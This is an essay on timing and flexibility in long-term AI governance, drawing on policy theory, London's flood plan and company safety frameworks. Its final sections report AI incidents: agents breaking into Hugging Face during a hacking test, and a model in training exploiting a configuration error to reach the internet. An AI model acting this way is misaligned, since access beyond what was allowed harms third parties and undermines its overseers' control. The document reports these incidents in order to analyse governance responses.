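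Even good scrutiny is useless if planners ignore the results. On Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo described how Japanese officers rehearsed the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one war game, the officer playing the Americans kept a fleet waiting to the north and used it to destroy the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed this result because they believed the Americans did not know they were coming. The Americans did know, and they did much the same thing in the actual battle.

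Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that he might regret the order of events in Plan A, where nothing important happens until the US reaches a deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation is easier to achieve and would make a deal more likely. The project's paid consultant made a similar criticism. Critics could identify this weakness because the plan set out events year by year.

Dates can also make a forecast look more exact than it is. Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028 before his team published *AI 2027*. Planners could give a range for a forecast, but they have to pick a single year for a deadline.

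### The case for small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended a much less ambitious way of governing in his article "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959). The University of Utah's notes on the article, *Muddling Through*, contrast two methods. In the "root" method, officials set their goals first and then analyse the policies that might achieve them. In the "branch" method, they choose goals and policies together.

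Lindblom's argument, known as *incrementalism*, has three premises. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a large policy or rank all the values it touches. The effects of a small change are easier to predict and correct, because the result resembles the present. And people who stand to lose can object at each step. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling stress that these objections are as important to Lindblom as the size of the steps, because he relied on the affected groups to prevent central planners' worst mistakes.

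Small steps can still add up. Five successive cuts of 20 per cent leave only about a third of the original amount. But some useful steps can't be small, and verification is probably one of them. Incrementalists also need time to notice a mistake and a chance to correct it. Genus and Stirling concede that their approach does not easily fit problems that need urgent, large-scale change. Kokotajlo challenges people who want to muddle through to describe what that would look like, and suggests it might look like the scenario in *AI 2027*, which ends badly.

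An incrementalist could answer that governments should take small steps more often. Yearly decisions would suit fast-moving AI better than a schedule for 2035, but they would not help against a disaster that left no second chance.

Lindblom's view has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. The anniversary essay *Incrementalism* describes his article as the most cited in the history of the journal *Public Administration Review*, but adds that this part of his work did not lead to a vibrant research programme.

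Karl Popper preferred to pursue one goal at a time, which he called *piecemeal* reform, partly because it lets governments learn more from their mistakes. A government that changes everything at once can't tell which change caused which result. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he also pointed out that a plan for an ideal society takes so long to carry out that people's ideals may change before it is complete.

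The usual objection is that some reforms work only in combination. Verification, for example, needs inspectors, equipment and access to arrive together. Popper could accept the combination as one reform with one purpose. The example plan's first phase is fairly good by his standard, because its three institutions arrive about three years apart, so governments could learn from each.

### What central planners can't see

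In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott studied ambitious government schemes that went badly wrong. In one of his examples, German foresters from the late eighteenth century replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which officials could count and sell easily. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second often did much worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and other species that kept the soil healthy. The damage took about a century to become clear.

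Scott argues that central officials have to simplify what they govern in order to measure it, and that they often leave out practical knowledge that only local people have. If officials can then impose their simplified version on people who can't resist, the results can be disastrous.

An international AI plan might avoid the worst of these failures. The great disasters Scott describes involved authoritarian states and populations too weak to oppose them, while a treaty organisation would have little power over its strongest members. The organisation could also measure some things accurately, since counting chips is a better way to estimate computing power than counting trees is to judge the health of a forest.

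But inspectors who concentrate on chips may miss better algorithms, which let developers do more with the same chips. Engineers inside the companies are the most likely to notice these improvements, but the example plan gives them no way to report what they see. Scott advised taking small steps, preferring reversible changes, and expecting surprises. The German foresters could have made the same mistakes without deadlines, so removing the dates from a plan would not answer his criticism.

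### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the hardest problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can control it fairly easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling). By then, companies have invested in the technology and other technologies depend on it, which Collingridge called *entrenchment*.

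People sometimes cite the dilemma as a reason to act early and sometimes as a reason to wait. It is a better argument for acting early in a way that governments can undo.

Let *c* be the cost of introducing a control now and *C* the higher cost of introducing it later. Let *p* be the probability that the control turns out to be necessary, and *u* the cost of removing it if it doesn't. A government that waits until it knows pays *C* only if the control is necessary, so it expects to pay *pC*. A government that acts now pays *c*, and also pays *u* if it was wrong. Acting now is cheaper when

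c + (1 − p)u < pC

If *c* is 10, *C* is 50 and *p* is 30 per cent, waiting costs 15 on average. Acting now costs 10 plus 0.7*u*, so it is better only if *u* is below about 7. A government can therefore justify acting on a danger that it thinks will probably not appear, provided it can remove the control at low cost. This calculation leaves out any harm the technology does before a late control takes effect, which would strengthen the case for acting now.

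Collingridge looked for technologies that would be cheap to correct. He preferred many small units to a few large ones, and low fixed costs when nobody could estimate the cost of fixing a mistake. According to Genus and Stirling, his warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

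The same signs can help judge institutions. The example plan's authority would take nine years to create, would be a single body for the whole world, and would probably depend on expensive inspection equipment. A channel for reporting accidents needs some trained officials and secure communications. If both turned out to be mistakes, governments could close the channel in a month but might need years to dismantle the authority.

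The reversible options that Collingridge preferred can cost more, because large units are often cheaper to run and twenty national inspectorates would duplicate much of each other's work. He also assumed that people would usually survive their mistakes and correct them. But a company that publishes a dangerous model can't take it back, so for AI the dilemma also supports restricting steps that developers can't reverse.

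### When an institution protects the plan

Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge thought experts tended to be too optimistic about an entrenched technology and to serve the large organisations that commissioned their work. They give the example of the leading 1930s authority on lead in the environment, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

A long plan could go wrong in the same way. Once a world AI authority exists, its staff will depend on it for their jobs, and many outside experts will depend on it for funding. If these people review the authority, they will have an incentive to conclude that the world still needs it.

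Following the plan might even produce evidence that seems to confirm it. Collingridge described energy planners who forecast generous growth in demand, just in case, and built power stations to meet it. Consumers then used the extra electricity, so the forecast looked right. Similarly, an authority might assume that dangerous AI needs huge data centres and license only those. Companies would then build huge data centres, and officials might conclude that their assumption had been right.

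An institution that defends itself also protects the plan from a government that wants to delay it, which Kydland and Prescott would see as an advantage. But it protects bad plans as well as good ones. Reviewers whom the authority doesn't pay or choose would make it easier to tell the two apart.

### Who may bind the people of 2055?

Anyone under about 47 in 2055 will have been too young to vote in 2026, or not yet born. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison, quoted in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), that the earth belongs to the living, so every constitution and law expires after 19 years. Enforcing one for longer, he wrote, was "an act of force and not of right". He took the figure from mortality tables, which suggested that most of the adults alive at the start would be dead by then. People now live much longer, so the same calculation would probably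 give thirty years or more, and the example plan might just fall within that limit.

Madison replied that some commitments, such as debts that pay for lasting improvements, benefit the people who inherit them. If all laws expired together, nobody could rely on contracts or property. People who inherit a law can also accept it tacitly by not repealing it.

Leaving an inherited rule in place counts as tacit acceptance only if people could repeal it. A parliament can repeal an inherited law by majority vote, but a treaty that needs every member's consent to change can stay in force after nearly everyone it covers has stopped wanting it. The arrangement's legitimacy therefore depends mainly on how easily people in 2055 could change it.

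Inaction can bind future generations too. If companies build superintelligence in 2030 and lose control of it, people in 2055 will have far less choice than under any treaty. This is the best reply to Jefferson. It justifies strong rules against irreversible acts, but does much less to justify choosing a permanent settlement for people not yet born.

### Agreements that expire

Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions should be explicitly temporary. It argues that AGI could enforce commitments indefinitely, while people today lack the wisdom to decide some questions for good, such as what rights AIs should have. Each arrangement would lapse after a set time, perhaps 20 years, unless its members renewed it. Forethought presents this as one of many ideas it has not examined deeply.

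Its main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. The members began with interim agreements. After five years they started to negotiate permanent ones, which came into force four years later. Forethought thinks the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the US to join.

Forethought also suggests measuring an agreement's life by the amount of computation AI has done. If members set the limit at 20 times the first year's computation, and the amount done each year doubled, the agreement would expire during the fifth year, as the total rose from 15 to 31 times the first year's. The agreement would come up for review sooner if AI advanced faster. But a member that wanted to get out of the agreement could make it expire sooner by running more computers.

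The biggest objection to expiry is that it encourages members to wait for the agreement to end. If an agreement to limit AI ends in 2046, a state that plans to race afterwards and needs three years to build data centres will start in 2043. Its rivals may guess this and start in 2042. Kydland and Prescott's logic applies again, since members act on what they expect to happen after the end date. The agreement may therefore lose its force years early.

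Intelsat's history offers a partial answer, because its members began new talks well before the permanent agreements replaced the interim ones. An AI treaty could require members to renegotiate after 20 years but keep the old terms in force until they agreed on new ones. A state that liked the old terms could then stall forever, though. That risk seems acceptable for accident reporting and inspections, because a gap in either could start a race. Letting an authority permanently decide which AIs people may build would be more dangerous, so that power should lapse unless members vote to keep it.

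### Dates, length or central direction?

Some of these arguments would apply just as well to a five-year plan, and others to a plan without any dates.

| Argument | For or against a dated thirty-year plan | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | For | Dates, or any other rule that is hard to change |
| Focal points | For | Dates |
| Visible failure | For | Dates that arrive while those who set them are in office |
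| Working backwards | For | Length, where preparation takes many years |
| Scenario scrutiny | For | Detail, with or without promised dates |
| False precision | Against | Dates |
| Deadlines that excuse inaction | Against | Length |
| Changing ideals and legitimacy | Against | Length |
| Incrementalism | Against | Central direction and large steps |
| Scott's critique | Against | Central direction |
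| Institutions that protect themselves | Against | Length and central direction |
| Collingridge's dilemma | Both | Early action and the cost of undoing it |

The arguments for fixing dates are strongest over the next few years, when the people who make a promise can still be held accountable for it. The arguments against long plans apply mostly to the example plan's two later phases. Scott's objection also applies to shorter and undated plans, because a world authority could ignore what engineers know on any timetable.

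## How do planners make decisions for decades without relying on one forecast?

Kokotajlo and Ord would choose different dates for AI controls largely because they give different probabilities, and no formula can show which of them is right. This is an example of *deep uncertainty*, in which experts cannot agree on the model of events or on the probabilities. A car insurer has an easier problem because it can predict fairly well how many customers will crash, even though it doesn't know which ones. Nobody has comparable figures for the arrival of dangerous AI or for sea level in 2100, so some researchers have looked for ways to choose a policy without first agreeing on a forecast.

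### Testing a policy against many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes proposed that analysts ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. Their method, *robust decision making*, grew out of work in the early 1990s at RAND, an American research organisation. Lempert and Popper recall that they had been struggling with climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to markets, two subjects on which nobody had a reliable model.

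In outline, the method has five steps:

1. Write down a policy and decide what would count as success.
2. List the things nobody can predict, and give each a range instead of a single value.
3. Have a computer combine values from those ranges into hundreds or thousands of futures, and calculate how the policy does in each.
4. Look for what the failures have in common.
5. Revise the policy to deal with them, test it again, and compare it with the alternatives.

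For the example plan, the unknowns might be the year dangerous AI arrives, the time states take to ratify a treaty, and the share of chips that inspectors miss. Suppose the plan failed in most futures where dangerous AI arrived before 2032, however few chips the inspectors missed. Then better searches for hidden chips would not make the plan work, but earlier verification might. The planners would still need to ask forecasters whether dangerous AI could plausibly arrive before 2032, but that is easier to answer than when it will arrive.

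RAND has also applied the method to defence. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) tested strategies for choosing a mix of munitions and found one that worked across a wide range of futures.

### Expected value and regret

A robust policy does acceptably in most futures compared with the alternatives, though it may not have the highest expected value. The table gives invented scores, from 0 to 100, for three policies on verifying AI development. Dangerous AI arrives by 2030 in the fast future, in the late 2030s in the medium one and after 2050 in the slow one.

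| Policy | Fast (20% chance) | Medium (30%) | Slow (50%) | Expected score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait ten years | 0 | 60 | 100 | 68 | 80 |
| Build the full system now | 80 | 70 | 30 | 52 | 70 |
| Start with light checks and expand them if necessary | 50 | 65 | 70 | 64.5 | 30 |

The expected score is the sum of each score multiplied by the chance of that future. For waiting, this is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.5 × 100 = 68, the highest of the three.

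*Regret* is the difference between the best available score in a future and the score of the policy the government chose. In the fast future, the best policy scores 80 and waiting scores 0, so waiting has a regret of 80. Light checks have regrets of 30, 5 and 30. They are never the best policy, but their largest regret is less than half that of either alternative, and they are the only policy that scores at least 50 in every future.

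A government that trusted these probabilities and cared only about the average score should wait. But a small change in the probabilities could reverse that choice. If the medium future stays at 30 per cent, light checks have the higher expected score once the fast future's probability rises above about 24 per cent. Officials therefore only have to agree on whether that probability is above or below 24 per cent. If they can't, they have a good reason to choose the policy with the smaller regret.

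### Planning to change course

Sometimes no single policy does well enough in every future, or the only one that does is too expensive. For such cases, *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) suggests designing a policy that can change. Its climate example is a safety valve, which keeps emissions falling but stops the cuts from becoming too expensive.

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) developed this idea into a way of planning a sequence of changes. Planners list possible actions and work out the conditions under which each would stop meeting its goal, called its *adaptation tipping point*. They then draw the actions as lines on a diagram like a metro map. Each line ends at its action's tipping point, and stations mark where planners can transfer to another line. Planners carry out the first actions, keep the later ones available,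 and choose *signposts*, which are measurements that show when a transfer will soon be needed.

Suppose a river wall will protect a town until the sea has risen another 50 centimetres. If the sea rises 3.6 millimetres a year, the wall would last about 140 years, and at 10.5 millimetres a year, about 48. Engineers can disagree about how fast the sea will rise and still agree that the tipping point is 50 centimetres.

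Planners still need some forecasting, because a replacement takes time. If it takes 15 years, they must start when 5 centimetres remain at the slow rate, or 16 at the fast one. But the forecast has to cover only the next 15 years instead of the whole century.

### London's flood plan

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, is a staged plan that works this way. It protects 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. The agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* divides the work into phases: maintenance and planning to 2035, higher riverside defences to 2050, and a new or upgraded Thames Barrier over the following half-century. The agency monitors the estuary every five years, updates the plan every ten, and says that the timing of the phases may change.

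The Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in east London. Walls upstream of it hold back ordinary high tides, and operators close the gates against larger ones. As the sea rises, more tides would top the walls, so operators have to close the gates more often. If closures averaged more than about 50 a year, engineers would have too little time for maintenance. The plan is to raise the upstream walls by up to about 50 centimetres, so that higher tides can pass safely and the gates close less often.

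That would not protect London from the biggest storms forever. Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the longer term:

- Upgrade the existing Barrier, with or without four areas of marsh to store flood water.
- Build a new barrier with a single set of gates, at either of two sites further downstream.
- Build a barrier with a second set of gates and locks for ships, at either of those sites or by converting the existing one.

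The four options without locks have very similar balances of costs and benefits. Current projections don't justify the more expensive designs with locks, but the agency expects to need one by 2120 whichever option it chooses first.

How soon all this becomes necessary depends on how fast the sea rises. PreventionWeb reported that research behind the original plan put the likely rise over the next century at 20 to 90 centimetres. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first ten years, adopted the highest of the UK's newer official projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, which also allows for the land sinking. At Southend, near the river's mouth, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year from 1911 to 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990.

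The reviewers tracked ten indicators: average sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, Barrier closures, population and property, erosion, habitat, the riverside's social and cultural value, and attitudes to flood risk. If projections change, the agency keeps the planned wall heights and changes the deadlines for reaching them.

In April 2023 the Environment Agency published the first full update to the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, and its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists several new deadlines.

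| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of downstream defences | 2040 | 2040 |
| First raising of upstream defences | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choice of a long-term option | 2050 | 2040 |
| Long-term option in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of upstream defences | 2100 | 2090 |

The update also reopened the choice between long-term options. The 2012 plan had favoured upgrading the Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach, but the economic advantage of these two options over the rest had shrunk. The agency now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream work instead of 5, so planning for the unchanged 2040 deadline has to start between 2025 and 2030, not in 2035.

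The 15-year change for the upstream walls came mostly from a model. In *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, Brand and Haigh simulated many possible combinations of sea level, tidal cycles, storm surges and forecasting errors to estimate future closures. The 2021 review, however, found no statistically significant increase in actual closures. Operators had closed the gates more than ten times in only three of the years since 1982, although one of those years had 50 closures. If the agency had waited for a trend to show in the annual count, it would have kept the later deadline.

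### Was the revision early enough?

In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one could take 30 years to build. On those figures, work would have to start between 2020 and 2030, yet the plan allows until 2040 to choose an option. According to the report, closures are also expected to reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls.

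In *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, Rosanes reports that some people inside the agency also doubt it can raise those walls in time, because it would need many landowners to cooperate. The agency maintains only 12 per cent of the estuary's fixed defences. The officials put the cost of a new barrier at £20 billion or more, against earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion.

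These are officials' views reported in a newspaper, and the agency has said publicly only that it is assessing options to upgrade or replace the Barrier. But even with the agency's own date of 2070, a 30-year project would have to start in the year of the decision, with no allowance for delay. London may have left the choice ten years too late, despite having more than a century of tide records and a public body that monitors the river. If so, planners misjudged how quickly the Barrier would wear out and how long people would take to replace it more than they misjudged the sea.

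### The Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris climate agreement uses a different kind of revision. Every five years, each country submits a new pledge to cut emissions, which should go further than its last. Countries also review their combined progress on a separate five-year cycle that began in 2023. Each government sets its own pledge, so the treaty relies on comparison and embarrassment to push governments to pledge more.

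Countries' climate pledges have become more ambitious, but slowly. The Environment Agency's 2021 review cited an estimate by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) that pledges at the time would lead to about 3°C of warming this century. NewClimate's *The Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives UNEP's November 2025 estimate as 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carry out their pledges in full, down from 2.6 to 2.8°C a year earlier. Pledges have also become broader. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) found that 89 per cent of the countries with new pledges had set targets for their whole economy, up from 81 per cent in the previous round.

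The world is still a long way from the treaty's aims. Fewer than a third of the parties had submitted new pledges by the end of September 2025. By 9 November, 113 had done so, and Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop, UN warns acceleration on climate action* (2025) reports a projection that global emissions in 2035 would be about 12 per cent below their 2019 level. They would need to fall by about 60 per cent to keep warming close to 1.5°C, according to Insurance Journal's *UN Sees World’s Emissions Falling 10% by 2035* (2025). PIK's *Lacklustre new 2035 climate targets barely make a dent in temperature projections* reports that countries are not on track to meet even their 2030 pledges, and that current policies alone would lead to 2.8°C of warming.

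It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the review cycle. Solar panels and batteries became far cheaper over the same years, and governments would have used more of them without a treaty. The cycle does give campaigners and voters a regular chance to compare promises with what is needed. But a Paris review can only show that governments are behind, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust one another's deadlines.

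### The objections

Keeping options open costs money. Until the Environment Agency chooses a long-term option, it needs rights to the land for all of them, where many others want to build. It has marked out 4 square kilometres around Long Reach and 7 around Gravesend, and may also need the marshes for flood storage. Analysts also have to build models and maintain the monitoring for decades. The usual reply is that these costs are small compared with the cost of a £20 billion barrier of the wrong kind or in the wrong place. This argument is convincing for large decisions that are hard to reverse, but a government choosing something cheap would do better to try it and see whether it works.

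A more difficult objection is that someone has to choose which futures to consider, and that choice can determine the answer. Suppose we add a fourth future to the verification table, in which a rival hides a large AI project that only the full system would detect. In that future, the full system scores 90, light checks 10 and waiting 0. The largest regret for light checks rises to 80, so the recommendation changes to the full system, whose largest regret is 70. Regret doesn't depend on how likely each future is, so an analyst could change the recommendation by adding a far-fetched one.

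Defenders can answer that the method exposes this judgement to criticism, because anyone can see the list of futures and argue about the hidden project. That is harder when an analyst has folded the project into an average. Planners can also bring probabilities back at the end, as with the 24 per cent threshold. These are good answers, but planners still need some sense of what is likely, if only to decide which futures to leave out. The evidence on long-range forecasts suggests they should get it by averaging many people's estimates.

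The third danger is that flexibility becomes delay. At every review, planners can say, usually correctly, that they will know more by the next one. London's planners had narrowed their choice to two options by 2012 but had widened it again by 2023. Planners can guard against delay by setting a deadline for each decision that leaves enough time to carry it out, and the agency brought its decision forward to 2040 for this reason. Such a deadline works like a backstop date, but it is only as reliable as the estimate of how long construction will take.

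### Is AI anything like the sea?

The sea at Southend rises by about 18 millimetres between five-year reviews. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 100,000-fold in the same period. To see no more than a fourfold change between reviews, planners would have to hold one about every seven months. The UN panel's yearly reports would be too infrequent for this, and a ten-year update would be far too infrequent.

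AI is also much harder to measure. Engineers can check a tide gauge against one in the next town, while METR and Naam disagree more than thirtyfold about the length of tasks AI can complete. There is no trusted model of an AI race either. Brand and Haigh could base their simulations on the known physics of tides. A computer could produce ten thousand futures for AI just as easily, but they would all follow from guessed rules, and their number might make the guesses look like evidence.

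The biggest difference is that people react to plans and the sea doesn't. Even in the estuary, the number of homes in the area covered by the plan grew by 17 per cent between 2009 and the 2021 review. Much of that is ordinary growth, but Kydland and Prescott's argument about flood plains suggests that good defences also encourage building. In an AI race, nearly everything planners care about changes in response to their plans. For instance, a state that knew which measurement would trigger an inspection could try to stay just below the threshold.

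The table of policies and futures, like the earlier formula for choosing a deadline, leaves out the policy's effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Analysts can account for this effect by writing out rivals' likely responses to each policy separately. RAND's use of the method for munitions suggests that analysts can apply it when opponents are involved, but they would need to understand those opponents fairly well.

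Robust decision making therefore suits AI better than adaptive pathways do. A stress test doesn't require the danger to be slow or easy to measure, and officials can do a rough one with three futures and no computer. Testing the example plan this way, with arrival dates of 2027, 2035 and 2045, showed that it had no emergency preparations before the end of 2028. Adaptive pathways need a warning that leaves enough time to respond. Governments could get one for measures they can introduce in weeks, such as asking companies to declare their largest training runs. But by the time a clear signal came, it would probably be too late to start on a verification system that takes five years to negotiate and build.

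## Can the phases of an AI plan depend on conditions instead of dates?

Conditions can replace dates for measures that companies or governments can take within weeks. They work much less well for a treaty, because a clear warning of dangerous AI would probably come too late to start negotiating one. In 2026 the leading AI companies reached some of the conditions they had set for themselves, rewrote others, and several times stopped or delayed work on new models. Their record is the best evidence so far on whether companies keep to such rules under pressure.

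### The parts of a condition rule

A condition rule has five parts: an indicator, a threshold, someone who certifies that the indicator has reached the threshold, a required action, and a time limit for that action. The table compares the driver who waits for cold weather before changing his tyres with a rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes.

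| Part | Winter tyres | Outside review at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Morning temperature | How much an AI model could speed up AI progress |
| Threshold | Below 7°C for a week | Two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year |
| Who certifies | The driver | Anthropic |
| Required action | Fit winter tyres | Have outside experts review the company's risk report, if the public version leaves out important information |
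| Time allowed | Until the garage has a free slot | Reviewers comment within 30 days of receiving the report |

A company has a reason not to declare that it has reached a threshold, because declaring it brings extra work and scrutiny, while most of the harm from keeping quiet would fall on other people. A driver checking for ice has no such reason to misread his thermometer, since he is the one who will skid.

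### A convention on the eve of an intelligence explosion

William MacAskill's *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (first published by Forethought, January 2026) proposes a global convention triggered by a condition instead of a date. Experts would define in advance a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. When the world reached it, the US would pause its most advanced AI development for a month and host the convention.

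A panel of leading experts would make the decision, guided by benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own frontier development and refrained from aggression such as stealing model weights. MacAskill is mainly thinking of China and some European countries. He expects the US to keep the final say, and compares this with the founding of the United Nations, whose charter he describes as almost entirely American.

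The delegates would draft several treaties. Some would restrict AI development or decide who may have superintelligence. Others would cover new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill wants one convention for all of these because the issues would become urgent at about the same time, and some will be ones nobody has thought of yet.

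The convention must happen before AI could take over and before one country is so far ahead that the others lose their bargaining power, such as the threat to withhold essential equipment. But it must also happen late enough that politicians can see the explosion is near and AI can help the delegates think. A threshold would turn a gradual process into a single event that governments could prepare for.

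A country in the lead might prefer to carry on and end up with most of the power. MacAskill replies that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal its models, interrupt its supplies or attack first, and that political leaders who already hold power have reason to fear an upheaval. He also thinks a country with a much longer lead would lose little by pausing for a month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On those figures, a month's pause would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of even a good lead.

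The convention suits an intelligence explosion that builds up over several months or a few years, which MacAskill considers most likely. If it took only weeks, delegates would arrive after the important decisions had been made, unless governments had already agreed to an automatic pause. If it took decades, governments could manage it through ordinary politics. One reader of the proposal worried that governments might wait for an explosion that never came and neglect the dangers of gradual progress. AI might also pass a benchmark and cause a false alarm.

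MacAskill thinks the most compelling alternative is to regulate all these matters now. He prefers to wait because people will know more later and have better AI to help them. He also expects a planned convention to encourage earlier work, since lawyers usually draft most of a new country's constitution well before the convention meets.

That early work would have to include nearly everything. The EU needed eight months just to amend its AI Act, so delegates could hardly write a dozen treaties in one month. MacAskill allows for an extension, but governments would still have to ratify the texts afterwards. Admission also depends on a verified pause, and building a system to verify one might take five years. The convention would be more useful as a deadline for negotiations already under way than as their start.

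Even a good agreement might not last, because the US could soon be strong enough to ignore it. MacAskill suggests that delegates could agree to continue AI development only as an international project. That might work, but the US would have to give up its advantage just when it is most valuable.

### The first if-then commitments

AI companies have used rules based on conditions since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its policy. Anthropic (2026) explains that it wanted to address risks that did not exist yet but could emerge quickly. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to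 a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail but left later ones largely undefined until it knew more. It hoped that reaching a threshold would also persuade other companies and governments to act.

Some of this worked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and add that the frameworks served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its third level of safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company says it has applied safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. A trigger can therefore lead a company to act even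 when the evidence is unclear, although these safeguards were fairly cheap.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the pledge to pause if safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic's main reason was that a company that stops alone lets the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It also found that it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments were doing little. Some of the strongest safeguards were beyond any single company. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

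The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also promises a delay if all its competitors can make such a case and its own protections are worse than theirs.

According to Williams and Freund, the old pledge was weaker than many people thought, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. They disliked the change at first but came to think that being honest about constraints was better than making a promise nobody would keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer give any weight to such promises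 from any AI company.

A condition-based rule binds an organisation weakly if the organisation can rewrite it before the condition is met. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, though, and changed the rules for levels it had not reached, so it did not cross a threshold and ignore the consequences. This case is also poor evidence about laws, which a company cannot repeal. The policy has remained easy to change, and Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May.

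La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, moving the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment, and said that no security incident had prompted the decision. According to Freedom Bunker, the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

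So Anthropic was willing to lose time even though no pledge required it to. But outsiders can't tell whether six weeks is enough, and the other companies did not stop. Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November.

### OpenAI reaches "Critical"

OpenAI has its own thresholds, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

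On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached this level. OpenAI immediately extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with software tools. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. It released GPT-6 Astra that month but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

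This trigger led to burdensome action within days. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work.

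But reaching the threshold did not prevent the release, because the framework lets OpenAI release a Critical model once it judges the safeguards sufficient. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other safeguards to catch what gets past these refusals. But OpenAI, which sells the model, had the final say on whether they are good enough for a model that can break into well-protected systems.

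The effect of the threshold is also hard to separate from that of an accident. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

In another incident, on 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

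| When | What prompted the action | What the company did | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2026 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI paused some training | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| August 2026 | Astra might be Critical | OpenAI tightened security and monitoring, then restricted cyber functions | No end date |
| September 2026 | A model reached the internet | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | 11 days |
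| November 2026 | Anthropic's own judgement | Anthropic delayed its next model | At least six weeks |

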